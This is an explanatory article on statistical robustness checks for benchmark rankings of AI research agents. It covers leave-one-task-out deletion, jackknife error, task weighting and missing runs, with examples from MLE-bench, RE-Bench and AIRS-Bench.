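# Leave-one-task-out and jackknife checks on AI research agent rankings

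## How AI research agents are scored and why one task can decide a ranking

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI systems with each other and with people. Benchmarks of AI agents that do machine learning research often have between 7 and 75 tasks, so an odd result on one or two can determine which agent ranks first, or whether agents beat human experts. Leave-one-task-out analysis recomputes a benchmark result once for each task, with that task removed. The jackknife uses the recomputed results to estimate how uncertain the original result was. Both help show whether a result depends on a few tasks.

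An AI research agent is a program that does machine learning work without step-by-step human direction. It reads a problem statement, writes code, trains models, checks the results and tries again. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and governs how it searches for a solution. One scaffold may stop after the model produces a single solution, while another keeps a tree of candidate solutions and continues to improve the best of them. Switching GPT-4o from a one-attempt scaffold to a tree search raised its average score from 0.06 to 0.31 on the AIRS-Bench scale, where 1 is the best published human result.

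A task is one problem in a benchmark, and a run is one attempt at one task by an agent or a person. A language model's output is partly random, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can have very different results. Evaluators therefore repeat runs, and often call the repeats seeds, after the number that starts a random number generator.

### From task results to one number

The nonprofit evaluator METR built RE-Bench, a suite of seven research-engineering tasks (also called environments). According to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), each task begins with a working implementation that the agent or person tries to improve. That implementation scores 0, and a reference solution that took an expert much longer than eight hours scores 1. Scores are continuous, and a solution better than the reference scores above 1.

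OpenAI's MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the best predictive model. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compares each submission with the competition's human leaderboard and reports the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned a bronze medal or better.

Newer suites are no larger. AIRS-Bench, from February 2026, has 20 tasks drawn from 17 machine learning papers, in areas from question answering to molecular modelling. The agent gets a dataset and a metric but no starting code, and tries to match the best published result. FML-bench, also from 2026, has 18 tasks.

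A medal rate is easy to average. Accuracies, forecasting errors and training times are not, because they come in different units, and so evaluators first convert them to a normalised score. Lupidi and colleagues use

normalised score = (φ(s) − φ(s_min)) / (φ(s_sota) − φ(s_min)), with φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − s_opt|

where s is the agent's raw score, s_min the worst score that any agent got on the task, s_sota the best published human result and s_opt the best score possible in principle. The logarithm gives equal credit for each tenfold cut in the distance from perfection. They average an agent's scores over its runs on a task, counting a failed run as 0, and then average over the 20 tasks.

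The top three of the 14 agents tested scored 0.402, 0.400 and 0.391. These scores are averages over 20 tasks, so the leader would have lost its 0.002 lead if it had scored 0.04 lower on any single task. The winner also depends on how the results are summarized. Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, count only which agent did better on each task, not by how much, and they move the third-placed agent to first.

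The 20 tasks also don't count equally in practice. On the five hardest, the average score over all agents was 0.02, so those tasks barely distinguish the agents. On the five easiest, agents with a tree-search scaffold averaged 0.67 and agents with a single attempt averaged 0.11. Those five tasks account for almost 60 percent of the total gap between the two kinds of scaffold. Counting the tasks in a suite can therefore overstate the evidence for a ranking.

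### Why the suites are small

Each run takes hours. One pass through MLE-bench's 75 competitions, at 24 hours each, uses 1,800 GPU hours, and Chan and colleagues repeated most experiments three times. One pass with OpenAI's o1-preview also used about 127 million input tokens. AIRS-Bench allows 24 hours on one H200 GPU per run and calls for at least ten runs per task, which comes to 4,800 GPU hours for a single agent. Shorter tasks cost less per run, but the total can still be large. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents across many benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs.

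Human attempts cost even more, since an hour of a machine learning engineer's time costs many times as much as an hour on one GPU. For RE-Bench, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. It recruited them from staff contacts, job applicants and graduate schools, and matched them to tasks by specialism. This took 568 hours of skilled work for seven tasks, or about ten attempts per task. Each extra attempt at a task also needs someone who has not done it before.

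Adding tasks also improves precision slowly. The uncertainty from the choice of tasks falls with the square root of their number, so halving it on MLE-bench would take four times as many competitions, 300 in all, and 7,200 GPU hours per pass. Benchmark builders have mostly chosen fewer tasks instead. OpenAI offers a "Lite" version of MLE-bench with 22 competitions, and the AIRS-Bench team built about 100 tasks before cutting them to 20 to save GPU time.

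Lupidi and colleagues chose the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks by searching for the set on which their agents' averages came closest to those on the full pool. No agent's average moved by more than 0.02, though 0.02 is ten times the gap between first and second place. This is decent evidence that a small suite can stand in for a larger one, at least for the agents used in the search, but the match may not hold for a new kind of agent.

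### Three sources of error

The most visible variation in agent scores is between runs. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5 averaged 30.75 over three runs of one research task, with a standard deviation of 37.39, while its best run reached 80.4. Variation between runs can also raise scores under some scoring rules. METR left one RE-Bench task out of its evaluation of the model DeepSeek-V3 because success on it depended largely on lucky guesses at numbers, and METR's best-of-k scoring, which keeps the best of k separate runs, rewards luck.

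Variation between tasks is separate from variation between runs. An agent may be good at fine-tuning text classifiers and poor at audio, so its average depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark's builders happened to choose. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with no variation between runs. Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Another draw of 100 questions would typically shift a model's count by about 5, so the lead of 2 is almost no evidence of which model is better.

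Wang splits the total variance of a score into these two parts. Let V_task be the variance between tasks in an agent's expected score, and V_run the average variance between runs of the same task. For an average over J tasks with K runs of each,

(standard error)² = V_task / J + V_run / (J × K)

The standard error measures how far the average would typically move if someone repeated the evaluation with new tasks and new runs. Extra runs raise K and shrink the right-hand term towards zero, but they don't change V_task / J.

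An error bar computed only across repeated runs omits V_task / J. OpenAI asks entrants to the public leaderboard in its *MLE-Bench* code repository for at least three runs per competition and the standard error across those runs. One entry from February 2026 has a medal rate of 90.91 ± 0.00 percent on the 22 Lite competitions. The standard error is zero because the agent won 20 medals out of 22 in every run, but its rate could differ on another 22 competitions. If it won medals in the same 20 competitions every time, the standard error across tasks is about 6 percentage points.

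The original MLE-bench paper has a milder form of the problem. Its standard errors match a formula that treats 36 runs on each of 75 competitions as 2,700 independent results. For GPT-4o, this gives 8.7 ± 0.5 percent. More runs on the same 75 competitions would shrink the error towards zero, but they would not show how the agent would do on other competitions.

Where task-by-task results are public, anyone can compare the error from run-to-run variation with the error from task-to-task variation. For example, *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer, though these are not research tasks. The model got full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on six. These counts give a standard error for the full-credit rate of roughly half a percentage point across runs and 4.6 points across tasks.

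Wang compared many pairs of models question by question and found that differences between runs usually added more noise than the choice of questions did. When that is the case, repeating runs is well worth the money. But all of Wang's data come from evaluations that mark answers right or wrong, so the finding may not hold for seven long tasks with continuous scores.

The run-only error bar is the right one for someone who cares about exactly these tasks and no others. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance that the US standards agency issued in February 2026, separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and some pairs of models that differ clearly on the fixed set do not differ clearly on the wider population. People who read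 a ranking of research agents nearly always want to know which agent is better at research in general, so the task is the natural unit of evidence. Accordingly, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, average three runs within each task before computing an error across tasks.

Defects in a task are the remaining source. A scoring script may contain a bug, or the files that an agent receives may contain the answers. METR dropped one of 77 tasks from another of its suites after finding an error in the scoring function. OpenAI lists several MLE-bench competitions with known faults. In one of them, agents predict which requests for free pizza succeeded, but a field in the data reveals the outcome. Repeated runs won't expose such a fault, because an agent that finds the leaked answer will probably find it again, so the run-to-run error will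 look small. In a table of scores, a defective task can look the same as a task at which one agent excels.

### How far one task can move an average

How much a single task can distort an agent's average score depends on whether the task's score has a ceiling. If every task is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, as with medals, changing one result moves an average over J tasks by exactly 1/J, and removing a task moves it by at most 1/J. If the agent passed the removed task, its original average was at least 1/J, so the task's score was at most (J − 1)/J above that average. Removing the task shifts the average by that distance divided by J − 1, which is at most 1/J. The same reasoning applies in the other direction for a failed task. The limit also holds when each task's score is an average of several runs, because that score still lies between 0 and 1.

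| Number of tasks | Example | Most that one pass/fail task can move the average |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | MLE-bench | 1.3 points |
| 22 | MLE-bench Lite | 4.5 points |
| 20 | a suite the size of AIRS-Bench | 5 points |
| 7 | a suite the size of RE-Bench | 14.3 points |

The limit gives a quick first check on a published ranking. One task can account for a 10-point lead across seven tasks, but not across 75 pass/fail tasks.

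When scores are unbounded, there is no limit to how much one task can add to an agent's lead. If a benchmark averages scores over J tasks, a task on which agent A beats agent B by a margin m adds m/J to A's lead. For example, if B is ahead by 0.1 on six of seven tasks and A is ahead by 0.7 on the seventh, A wins the benchmark by about 0.014.

The AIRS-Bench formula also lets one task change a ranking. Suppose a task is scored by accuracy, the worst agent got 0, and the best published result is 0.9. An agent that reaches 0.9 gets a normalised score of 1, one that reaches 0.99 gets 2, and one that reaches 0.999 gets 3. Going from 0.9 to 0.999 on this task would raise the 20-task average by 0.10, slightly more than the gap between the first and fourth agents in the paper.

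Evaluators can limit one task's influence on a ranking by turning continuous scores into passes and fails. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page shows METR's results in this form, as a grid of seven tasks by 37 models. The outcome then depends on where the pass mark lies. METR used 0.8 in its DeepSeek-V3 evaluation and conceded that this was probably too high for some tasks and too low for others. A pass mark also hides the difference between a marginal improvement and a very large one, which may be what a reader most wants to know about a research agent. With only seven tasks, a single pass is still worth about 14 percentage points.

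Finding out whether one task is responsible for a result requires going back to the task-by-task scores, leaving out each task in turn, and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The overall score and its run-to-run error bar are not enough to settle this.

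## Stating the claim and preparing the task-by-task scores

Dropping a task can overturn one conclusion but not another, so an analyst first has to decide which conclusion to test. Most published claims about research agents concern one of five things: how high an agent scores, how far it leads another agent, which agent comes first, how all the agents rank, or whether an agent crosses a threshold such as the human average.

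### Five kinds of claim

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, define the first two as quantities that an evaluator estimates from benchmark data. If θ_Aj is agent A's expected score on task j, then over J tasks

level of A = (1/J) Σ_j θ_Aj

gap between A and B = level of A − level of B

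The other three claims are about score gaps. A leads if its gap to every rival is positive. The full order holds if every agent has a positive gap to the next one down, so a single swap makes the claim false. A threshold claim compares A's score with a fixed number or with people's scores on the same tasks.

The invented scores below show how differently these claims can react.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | All five | Without task 1 | Without task 5 |
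|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.525 |
| Agent B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.525 |
| Agent C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| Human experts | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.4875 |

Task 1 is easy for everyone, so dropping it lowers every average. A's level falls from 0.50 to 0.40, but A still ranks first and its lead over B barely changes. The full order does change, because C was weakest on task 1 and now passes B. Whether A still beats the humans depends on how the claim defines the human threshold. A falls below a fixed threshold of 0.45, but if the threshold is the human average on the remaining tasks, A stays 0.05 ahead. Dropping task 5 instead raises A's level and eliminates its lead over B.

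*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found the same difference between levels and rankings in real benchmarks. When it reduced eight agent benchmarks to fewer tasks, rankings were preserved better than absolute scores. With the best method of choosing tasks, even the worst result had 90 percent of agent pairs in the right order. This supports a claim about the leader less strongly than it seems to, because the pairs that swap are probably the close ones, and the top two agents are often close.

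A claim also has to make clear whether it ranks agents (fixed pairs of model and scaffold) or the underlying models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how reliably nine agent benchmarks rank their entrants, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for agents, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for models compared across scaffolds. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the model figures by at most about 0.10. Dropping tasks can therefore test whether one agent beats another, but it can't show that the winning agent has the better model.

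The number of attempts also belongs in the claim. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that o1-preview won a medal on MLE-bench in 16.9 percent of single attempts, and in 34.1 percent of cases when it had eight attempts at a competition. The label "any medal" can obscure this difference because it has two meanings. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports an "any medal" result of 54 competitions out of 75, counting a competition if at least one of three runs won a medal. On OpenAI's leaderboard, "any medal" means a medal of any colour, and the rate is an average over runs. A competition with one medal in three runs adds a full point to the first count and a third of a point to the second, so removing it affects the two results differently.

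The result of a leave-one-task-out check also depends on the measure used. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) avoided medal counts because its small agents won medals only on the same one or two competitions, however much they improved on others. Dropping those competitions would reduce such an agent's medal count to zero but might barely change its average leaderboard position.

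### The table of tasks by agents

The working data is a table with one row per task and one column per agent. Each cell holds the agent's average score over its runs on that task. For each cell, the analyst also needs the number of runs, the number that failed and why, and the version of the task. Versions matter because the tasks in a suite can change while its name stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR's Time Horizon 1.1 update added 73 tasks to one suite, removed 15, and revised 53 of those that stayed.

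Averaging within tasks first gives every task the same weight. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, write this two-step average for test questions grouped into tasks, and it works the same way for runs. With K_j runs on task j and s_jk the score of run k,

task-weighted score = (1/J) Σ_j [ (1/K_j) Σ_k s_jk ]

Pooling all the runs and taking one average gives task j a weight of K_j divided by the total number of runs. Suppose that two agents each make 20 runs at a cheap task and 4 runs at each of two expensive ones:

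| | Task 1 (20 runs) | Task 2 (4 runs) | Task 3 (4 runs) | Pooled runs | Average of task means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 16 passes (0.80) | 1 pass (0.25) | 1 pass (0.25) | 18/28 = 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Agent B | 10 passes (0.50) | 2 passes (0.50) | 2 passes (0.50) | 14/28 = 0.50 | 0.50 |

Agent A leads when all runs are pooled, but agent B leads when each task's mean score counts equally. Pooling gives task 1 a weight of 71 percent instead of 33 percent, only because the task took few resources to repeat and so was run more often.

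Unequal run counts between agents are a bigger problem, because pooling the runs can then give two identical agents different scores. Suppose agents A and B both pass an easy task 80 percent of the time and a hard one 20 percent of the time. If A makes ten runs at the easy task and five at the hard one, and B does the reverse, A's pooled rate is 0.60 and B's is 0.40. Hardy and colleagues point out that an easy task cancels out of a comparison only when the agents share the same conditions and weights.

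Public tables don't always weight tasks equally. The model averages on Stanford AIMS Lab's RE-Bench page look like pooled rates. Claude Opus 4.6 has 0.9744, which matches 38 passes in 39 runs, and one GPT-4 version has 0.0133, which matches 1 in 75. Neither 39 nor 75 is divisible by seven, the number of tasks. Anyone dropping a task from these results should recompute the scores from the individual runs.

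The argument for pooling is that it gives more weight to the tasks with the most precise scores, whereas a task mean from two runs can be very noisy. In an example from Longjohn and colleagues, two models tie on tasks of 10,000 and 20,000 test questions, but on a task of 200, one gets 115 right and the other gets 100. The better model leads by 2.5 percentage points on task means and 0.05 points on pooled questions, and the larger figure comes entirely from the smallest task. Still, for a claim about research ability across tasks, how often someone happened to run each task is a poor reason to weight it. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, reports both versions, one averaging the percentages for each paper and the other pooling all the criticisms it scored.

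### Missing cells and failed runs

Tables of agent results are often incomplete. The Stanford grid is 97 percent full, which leaves about eight of its 259 cells empty. In METR's RE-Bench comparison, most agents had at least four runs per task, but one had only two on one task. On AIRS-Bench, *AIRA_2* (2026) compares three or four runs of a new agent with ten runs of the older ones. It also shows only the two best earlier agents on each task, so the agents in the "baseline" rows vary by task and the rows don't give complete results for any one of them.

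An agent with a missing result on a hard task gets an inflated average if the analyst skips that task. Himmi and colleagues warn that both common fixes, discarding data and ignoring tasks, can bias a ranking. Their method instead averages over every rank the missing system could have had on the task. This is reasonable if the result is missing because of cost, but too generous if the agent kept crashing.

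For a claim about two agents, the simplest rule is to use only the tasks both attempted. With more agents, each pair may share a different set of tasks, and the pairwise results may not give a consistent ranking. Another option is to replace a missing score with the lowest plausible value and then the highest. If the conclusion is the same both times, it doesn't depend on the missing score.

Failed runs need their own scoring rule, because some common conventions can raise scores and others can lower them. METR ignored runs that ended in server errors, but acknowledged that this might inflate scores because a careless agent can cause such errors. On OpenAI's leaderboard, some entries with incomplete sets of runs had the missing runs filled in with failing scores, which can lower a score but not raise it. *NatureBench* (2026) reports results both with −1.0 for every task without a valid score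 and for valid tasks only. A sensible default is to count a failed run as a failure unless the logs show that the host machine caused the problem.

The analyst should also note why some tasks have more runs than others. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out what happens when a task's difficulty affects its chance of entering the analysis. The example used a measure of how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, with a true value of 1. The estimate converged to 1.14 when tasks the agent tends to fail were more likely to enter, and to 1.73 when tasks it tends to pass were more likely to enter. Collecting more tasks in the same way would not remove the error. A ranking that keeps only tasks with at least three runs may have a similar problem if evaluators reran the hard tasks more often.

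### What to recompute after each deletion

If the result is a plain average of scores that were normalised one task at a time, the analyst can drop a task by deleting its row and averaging again. RE-Bench scores work this way, because each task's 0 and 1 come from its own starting and reference solutions. The AIRS-Bench formula also uses only the task's own numbers, but its zero point is the worst score that any agent got, so dropping an agent can change the remaining scores even though dropping a task does not. The formula also gives an infinite value for a perfect score, because it takes the logarithm of the distance from the optimum, which is then zero. *AIRA_2* includes such a case on a coreference task, where an agent had one perfect run. Until the analyst caps or removes that value, the agent's average stays infinite when any other task is dropped.

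Some scores depend on every model and benchmark in the table. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) rescales ratings so that 50 is the average model and 10 points is one standard deviation, and refits them from scratch whenever models or benchmarks change. Dropping a benchmark on which one model was far ahead can shrink the standard deviation and so spread the other models' scores further apart. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) instead sets the minimum and range of one of its scales from a fixed panel of models and holds them constant. When a task is dropped, keeping such constants fixed isolates the effect of that task's own scores, while recomputing them shows what the published method would have produced without the task. Either approach is legitimate, but the analyst should state which one was used.

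When a task is dropped, a percentile has to be recalculated against human scores on the remaining tasks. For example, METR put DeepSeek-V3 level with a 24th-percentile human expert over six RE-Bench tasks. Removing one of those tasks would change both the model's average and the spread of human scores.

Head-to-head ratings such as Elo usually come from a model fitted to all the wins and losses together. If every agent has a result on every task, the ratings put agents in the same order as their total wins, so recounting wins after deleting a task is enough to check the ranking. Finding the new gaps between ratings requires refitting the model. On a suite of seven tasks, the refit can fail because deleting a task may remove an agent's only defeat, and an agent that wins every remaining comparison has no finite rating. If many results are missing, the deleted task may also have been the only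 one with results from both of two groups of agents, leaving no way to compare the groups.

Fitted curves have to be refitted for the same reason. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) summarises an agent by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon h comes from a logistic curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log h − log t)))

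where t is the time that a task takes a person and β is the steepness of the curve. There is no column of task scores to average here. A task at the sparse end of the range can pull on the curve more than one in the crowded middle, and METR had relatively few tasks longer than four hours.

The weights in such a fit change too. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, a group of tasks with a similar setup and scoring system. In a family of four, each task has a weight of 0.50, for a total of 2.00. If one task is removed, the weights of the other three should rise to 0.58 each, for a total of 1.73. Deleting the task's row and keeping the old weights would give the family a total of 1.50.

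### Choosing tasks or families as the unit

When tasks come in families, the analyst has to choose between deleting single tasks and deleting whole families. METR's 83-task suite contained 30 families plus the seven RE-Bench tasks, each a family of its own. One family tests web hacking, with separate tasks for two kinds of attack. The 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite include text normalisation in English and in Russian, and two monthly rounds of the same tabular series. An agent with a good method for one task in such a pair probably has one for the other. If the analyst drops only the English task, the Russian one may preserve the result, and the check will look more reassuring than it should.

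A shared name is weak evidence that two tasks belong to the same family. For example, *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* includes two competitions from the Jigsaw series that have different data and metrics. A better test is whether agents that score well above their own average on one task also tend to do so on the other. When there are too few agents to tell, a shared dataset or codebase is a reasonable guide.

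An analyst can delete whole families of tasks and still use the published average over individual tasks. Giving each family equal weight in the average, however, changes the claim itself.

### Writing the rules down before seeing the results

A suite of seven tasks allows seven deletions of one task and 21 deletions of two. A suite of 75 tasks allows 75 and 2,775. The analyst also chooses the claim, the units and the rules for failed runs, so someone who looks at the scores first can often find a combination that supports or overturns a close result. Fixing all these choices in advance removes most of that freedom.

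*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) picked ten MLE-bench competitions for the variety of their data before the final benchmarking, without using the rankings of the configurations under test, and then analysed all ten. One of them is the pizza-request competition, in which a data field reveals the answer. Choosing tasks in advance protects against picking them to suit a result, but it doesn't exclude broken tasks, so the plan also needs a rule for known defects.

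Some reasons for excluding a task should worry a reader more than others. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* dropped one held-out competition because its grader needed an unavailable software package, a reason unrelated to the agents' scores. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, used 17 of the 22 Lite competitions and left out five on which their agents rarely make progress. That rule depends on results, and its effect varies with the claim. If every agent would have scored zero on the five, including them would cut all the averages to 77 percent of their reported values without changing the order or the percentage improvement of one method over another. If one agent could make progress on some of them, the order might change as well.

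A usable plan fits in a few sentences, such as, "Agent A has a higher average normalised score than agent B on the 20 tasks in this version. We average runs within each task and score a failed run as 0 unless the host machine caused the failure. We drop each task in turn, recompute the normalisation, and call the result fragile if B ties or beats A after any deletion."

Someone checking a ranking that is already public can't make these choices blind, but they can still take the claim word for word from the publication, keep the publisher's scoring rules for the main result, and report the result of deleting each task in turn instead of a chosen few. OpenAI asks entrants to the current MLE-bench leaderboard to count competitions with known defects in their overall scores until a corrected version comes out, so a result without those competitions belongs beside the official score, with its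 own label.

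## Dropping one task at a time

To test a claim that agent A beats agent B, an analyst needs only the paired difference on each task, which is A's average score minus B's. The check requires no new runs of either agent and takes seconds in a spreadsheet.

1. Subtract B's score from A's on each of the J tasks to get the differences d_1 to d_J.
2. Average them. A leads if the average is positive.
3. Delete task 1 and average the other J − 1 differences.
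4. Put task 1 back, delete task 2, and continue until every task has been out once.
5. Compare the J results with the full average and with zero.

For a claim about a fixed threshold, the analyst subtracts the threshold from each task score instead of B's score. For a claim that A ranks first, the analyst has to compare A with every rival, because the agent that takes first place after a task is dropped may have been third or fourth before.

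### The formula for a plain average

There is a shortcut when the result is a plain average and deleting one task leaves the scores on the others unchanged. The J differences add up to J × mean. Without task i, the remaining J − 1 differences add up to J × mean − d_i, so

mean without task i = (J × mean − d_i) / (J − 1)

The influence of task i is the full mean minus this value:

influence of task i = mean − (J × mean − d_i) / (J − 1) = (d_i − mean) / (J − 1)

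A positive influence means the task increases A's average lead. If A wins a task by less than its average lead, the influence is negative, and deleting that task increases the average. The influences add up to zero, which is a useful check on the arithmetic.

The same formula shows when a deletion reverses the order. Suppose A leads, so the mean is positive. B moves ahead when the mean without task i is negative, and since J − 1 is positive, that depends only on the sign of J × mean − d_i. The order therefore reverses exactly when

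d_i > J × mean = d_1 + d_2 + … + d_J

Dropping a task puts A behind only if A's margin on that task exceeds the sum of its margins on all tasks, including that one. This means A is behind on the other tasks taken together. If the margin equals the sum, dropping the task produces a tie.

In a weighted average where task i has weight w_i and the weights add up to W, the task's influence is w_i × (d_i − mean) / (W − w_i), and deleting it reverses the order when w_i × d_i > W × mean. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* averages ten MLE-bench competitions, counting six easier ones once and four harder ones twice, so W is 14. Scores run from 0 for a do-nothing submission to 100 at the gold medal threshold. With the model gpt-6-sol, the best way of storing an agent's past attempts scored 94.7 and the baseline scored 93.2. Deleting one of the harder competitions would reverse that 1.5-point lead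 if the best method beat the baseline by more than 10.5 points on it. For an easier competition, the margin would have to be more than 21 points.

### An invented example with seven tasks

The scores below are invented and, like those on RE-Bench, have no ceiling.

| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Difference | A's lead without the task | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.10 | +1.20 | −0.025 | +0.175 |
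| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 | +0.183 | −0.033 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.158 | −0.008 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 | +0.192 | −0.042 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.175 | −0.025 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 | +0.200 | −0.050 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 | +0.167 | −0.017 |
| All seven | 0.643 | 0.493 | +0.150 | | |

A leads B by an average of 0.15 across the seven tasks. Without task 1, B leads by 0.025. This is expected under the reversal rule, because A's lead on task 1 (1.20) is larger than its total lead over all seven tasks (1.05). Dropping any other task leaves A ahead by between 0.158 and 0.200. A and B each win three tasks and tie on one, so the count of wins doesn't support A's lead either.

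Without task 1, the two agents are about level. B leads by 0.025 on the remaining six tasks, too small a lead to show that B is the better agent.

The size of A's win on task 1 has no effect on who leads when that task is dropped. If A had won it by 0.20 instead of 1.20, A's overall lead would have been only 0.007, but B would still lead by 0.025 without the task. A huge margin on one task makes the overall lead look more convincing, even though the other six results are the same.

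### Plotting and reading the results

A dot plot works well for the results, with one row per task and a dot at A's lead without that task. Vertical lines mark zero and the full lead. Sorting the rows by dot position puts the most influential tasks at the top and bottom. In the invented example, six dots would cluster just to the right of the full lead and one would be to the left of zero. A second panel with the paired differences shows how many tasks each agent won.

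The plot mainly shows the range of the dots, how many of them cross zero and which tasks produce the extremes. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports all three for a system in which teams of coding agents turn recurring problems into enforceable rules. The study compared these teams with the same kind of team without the rules on ten software projects, using two models. The rules raised the share of requirements completed in full by 6.51 percentage points. The gain stayed positive whichever project was dropped, ranging from 5.39 points without W04 to 7.98 without W01.

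A reader can work backwards from these figures to the result on a single task, because

d_i = J × mean − (J − 1) × (mean without task i)

This gives a gain of about 17 points for W04 and a loss of about 7 for W01. Both results are approximate because the calculation multiplies rounding errors in the published figures by J − 1, which is nine here.

Du and colleagues also recomputed the 95 percent confidence interval after each deletion. On a second measure, the pass rate on tests of requirements that the agents could see, the gain was positive after all ten deletions, but the interval excluded zero after only eight. They ran this check on three of the paper's four outcome measures, omitting tests of requirements withheld from the agents. On that measure, the gain for Claude Opus 4.6 was 19.4 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 49.3. Deletion results would be most useful for this measure because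 the interval barely excludes zero.

The range of leave-one-out values is not a confidence interval. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) tested agents on eight office tasks in a reconstructed pharmaceutical company. The agents met 8.7 percentage points more of the grading criteria when given files picked by an expert than when they had to search everything an employee could see. With any one task left out, the gain was between 6.4 and 11.8 points, while the 95 percent interval ran from 1.0 to 15.6. Any two of the eight leave-one-out results share six tasks, so they differ much less than results from fresh sets of tasks would. The jackknife corrects for this overlap when it turns leave-one-out results into a standard error.

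Hua and Lian's main estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to individual criteria, so they had to refit it after each deletion. The formula for a plain average still gives results close to the refitted ones. The expert's files helped most on a supplier audit, by 27.1 points, and hurt most on a task about defending a validation decision, by 13.0 points. With equal task weights, the average gain was 8.4 points. Deleting the supplier audit alone lowers it to 5.7, and deleting the validation task alone raises it to 11.5.

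When a benchmark ranks many agents, a plot for every pair becomes unreadable. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, uses a more compact table. For each alternative way of scoring the agents, it lists how many of the top three stayed in the top three, the largest move by any agent and how many agents moved two places or more. The leader and the top three never changed, and no agent moved more than two places. The same table could have one row per deleted task and an extra column for whether the leader stayed first.

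Kendall's tau between two rankings is 1 minus twice the share of agent pairs that swap order. In the worst case in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, 90 percent of pairs are in the right order, which corresponds to a tau of 0.80. Tau is a poor test of a claim about first place. With 14 agents there are 91 pairs, so if dropping a task swaps only the top two agents, tau is still 0.98.

### Share of the score and influence on a comparison

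A task can make up a large share of both agents' totals and still have little effect on the gap between them. In the invented example, task 5 accounts for 33 percent of A's total and 43 percent of B's, more than any other task. But the two agents tie on it, and dropping it raises A's lead only from 0.15 to 0.175.

Ko and colleagues report that one MLE-bench competition supplied more than half of the gold medals in their experiment. It did little to separate the methods they compared, because 17 of the 18 submissions to it won gold.

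A task can also determine which of two agents ranks higher while adding almost nothing to either agent's score. If A scores 0.05 on a very hard task, B scores 0, and their totals on the rest of the suite are equal, A's whole lead comes from the hard task.

A task's share of the lead is d_i divided by the sum of all the differences. In the example, task 1's share is 1.20 / 1.05, or 114 percent. Deleting a task reverses the order if its share is above 100 percent, which is equivalent to the reversal rule.

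Hardy and colleagues found something similar when they left out whole benchmarks from a set of nine. Their results changed by different amounts depending on which benchmark they withheld, and were sensitive to the removal of CORE-Bench Hard. They point out that how much a benchmark adds to a combined ranking depends on how far it separates the models relative to its noise, not just on how many tasks it has.

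### Origins in regression and meta-analysis

Statisticians developed deletion checks for regression, which fits a line or a more general equation to data. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed measuring how far the fitted coefficients move when an analyst deletes one data point. This measure, now called Cook's distance, combines how badly the equation fits the point with how strongly the point's position lets it affect the fit. If the equation contains only a constant, the fitted value is the mean, and Cook's expression for the change after a deletion reduces to (d_i − mean) / (J − 1), the influence formula above.

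In a plain average every task has equal weight, so dropping the task furthest from the mean changes the result most. In a regression, the point furthest from the fitted line isn't always the most influential. When Cook reanalysed employment data for 1947 to 1962, 1956 fitted the equation worst, but deleting it had little effect compared with deleting 1951, the first full year of the Korean War. An analyst who drops tasks from a fitted curve, such as the one behind METR's time horizon, should therefore refit it without each task in turn, not just without those far from the curve.

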